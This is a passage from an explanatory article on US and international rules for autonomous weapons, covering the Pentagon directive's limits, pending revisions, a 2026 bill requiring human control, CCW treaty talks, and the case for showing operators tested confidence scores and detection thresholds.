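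Other parts of the directive deal with uncertainty less directly. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or ask the operator for more input. This resembles abstention, but low confidence would trigger it only if the limits included a minimum confidence level. The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring could reveal that a detector's scores have become inaccurate in a new region, even if operators never see the scores.

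These rules may not apply to software like Maven, because the directive covers only weapon systems. A function that points out targets falls under the directive when it is part of a weapon, but the same function in separate intelligence software may not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system would require a new definition.

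The text may also change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. A revision could require systems to show confidence or weaken the existing interface rules.

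Sources disagree about whether the requirement for human judgement still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Defense Department memo from January had "apparently removed" it. But in June the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still cited it as part of the directive. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

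### Proposed laws and international talks

A bill introduced in July 2026 would put the requirement into law. Commanders and operators would have to retain appropriate levels of judgement in decisions about lethal force, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That would make the requirement harder to remove, but "appropriate" would still need a definition. Requiring a person to decide whether to fire, as the Patriot crew did, also doesn't determine what that person sees.

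Governments are also discussing an international agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The draft combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasizes the human role in the use of force. Human Rights Watch called this structure a valuable framework in its 1 September statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

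An agreement limited to autonomous weapons could leave out software that only advises people. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for those exchanges, described how armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A person may formally make all three decisions but rely on a machine's estimates for each.

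A rule that only required a percentage on every target could do harm, because a manufacturer could comply by displaying the detector's raw, untested scores. A better rule would require the manufacturer to test the scores in the conditions of use and to tell operators about any threshold that hides detections. Armed forces have good reason to keep the threshold secret, since an enemy could use it to design camouflage, but this doesn't justify withholding it from their own operators.
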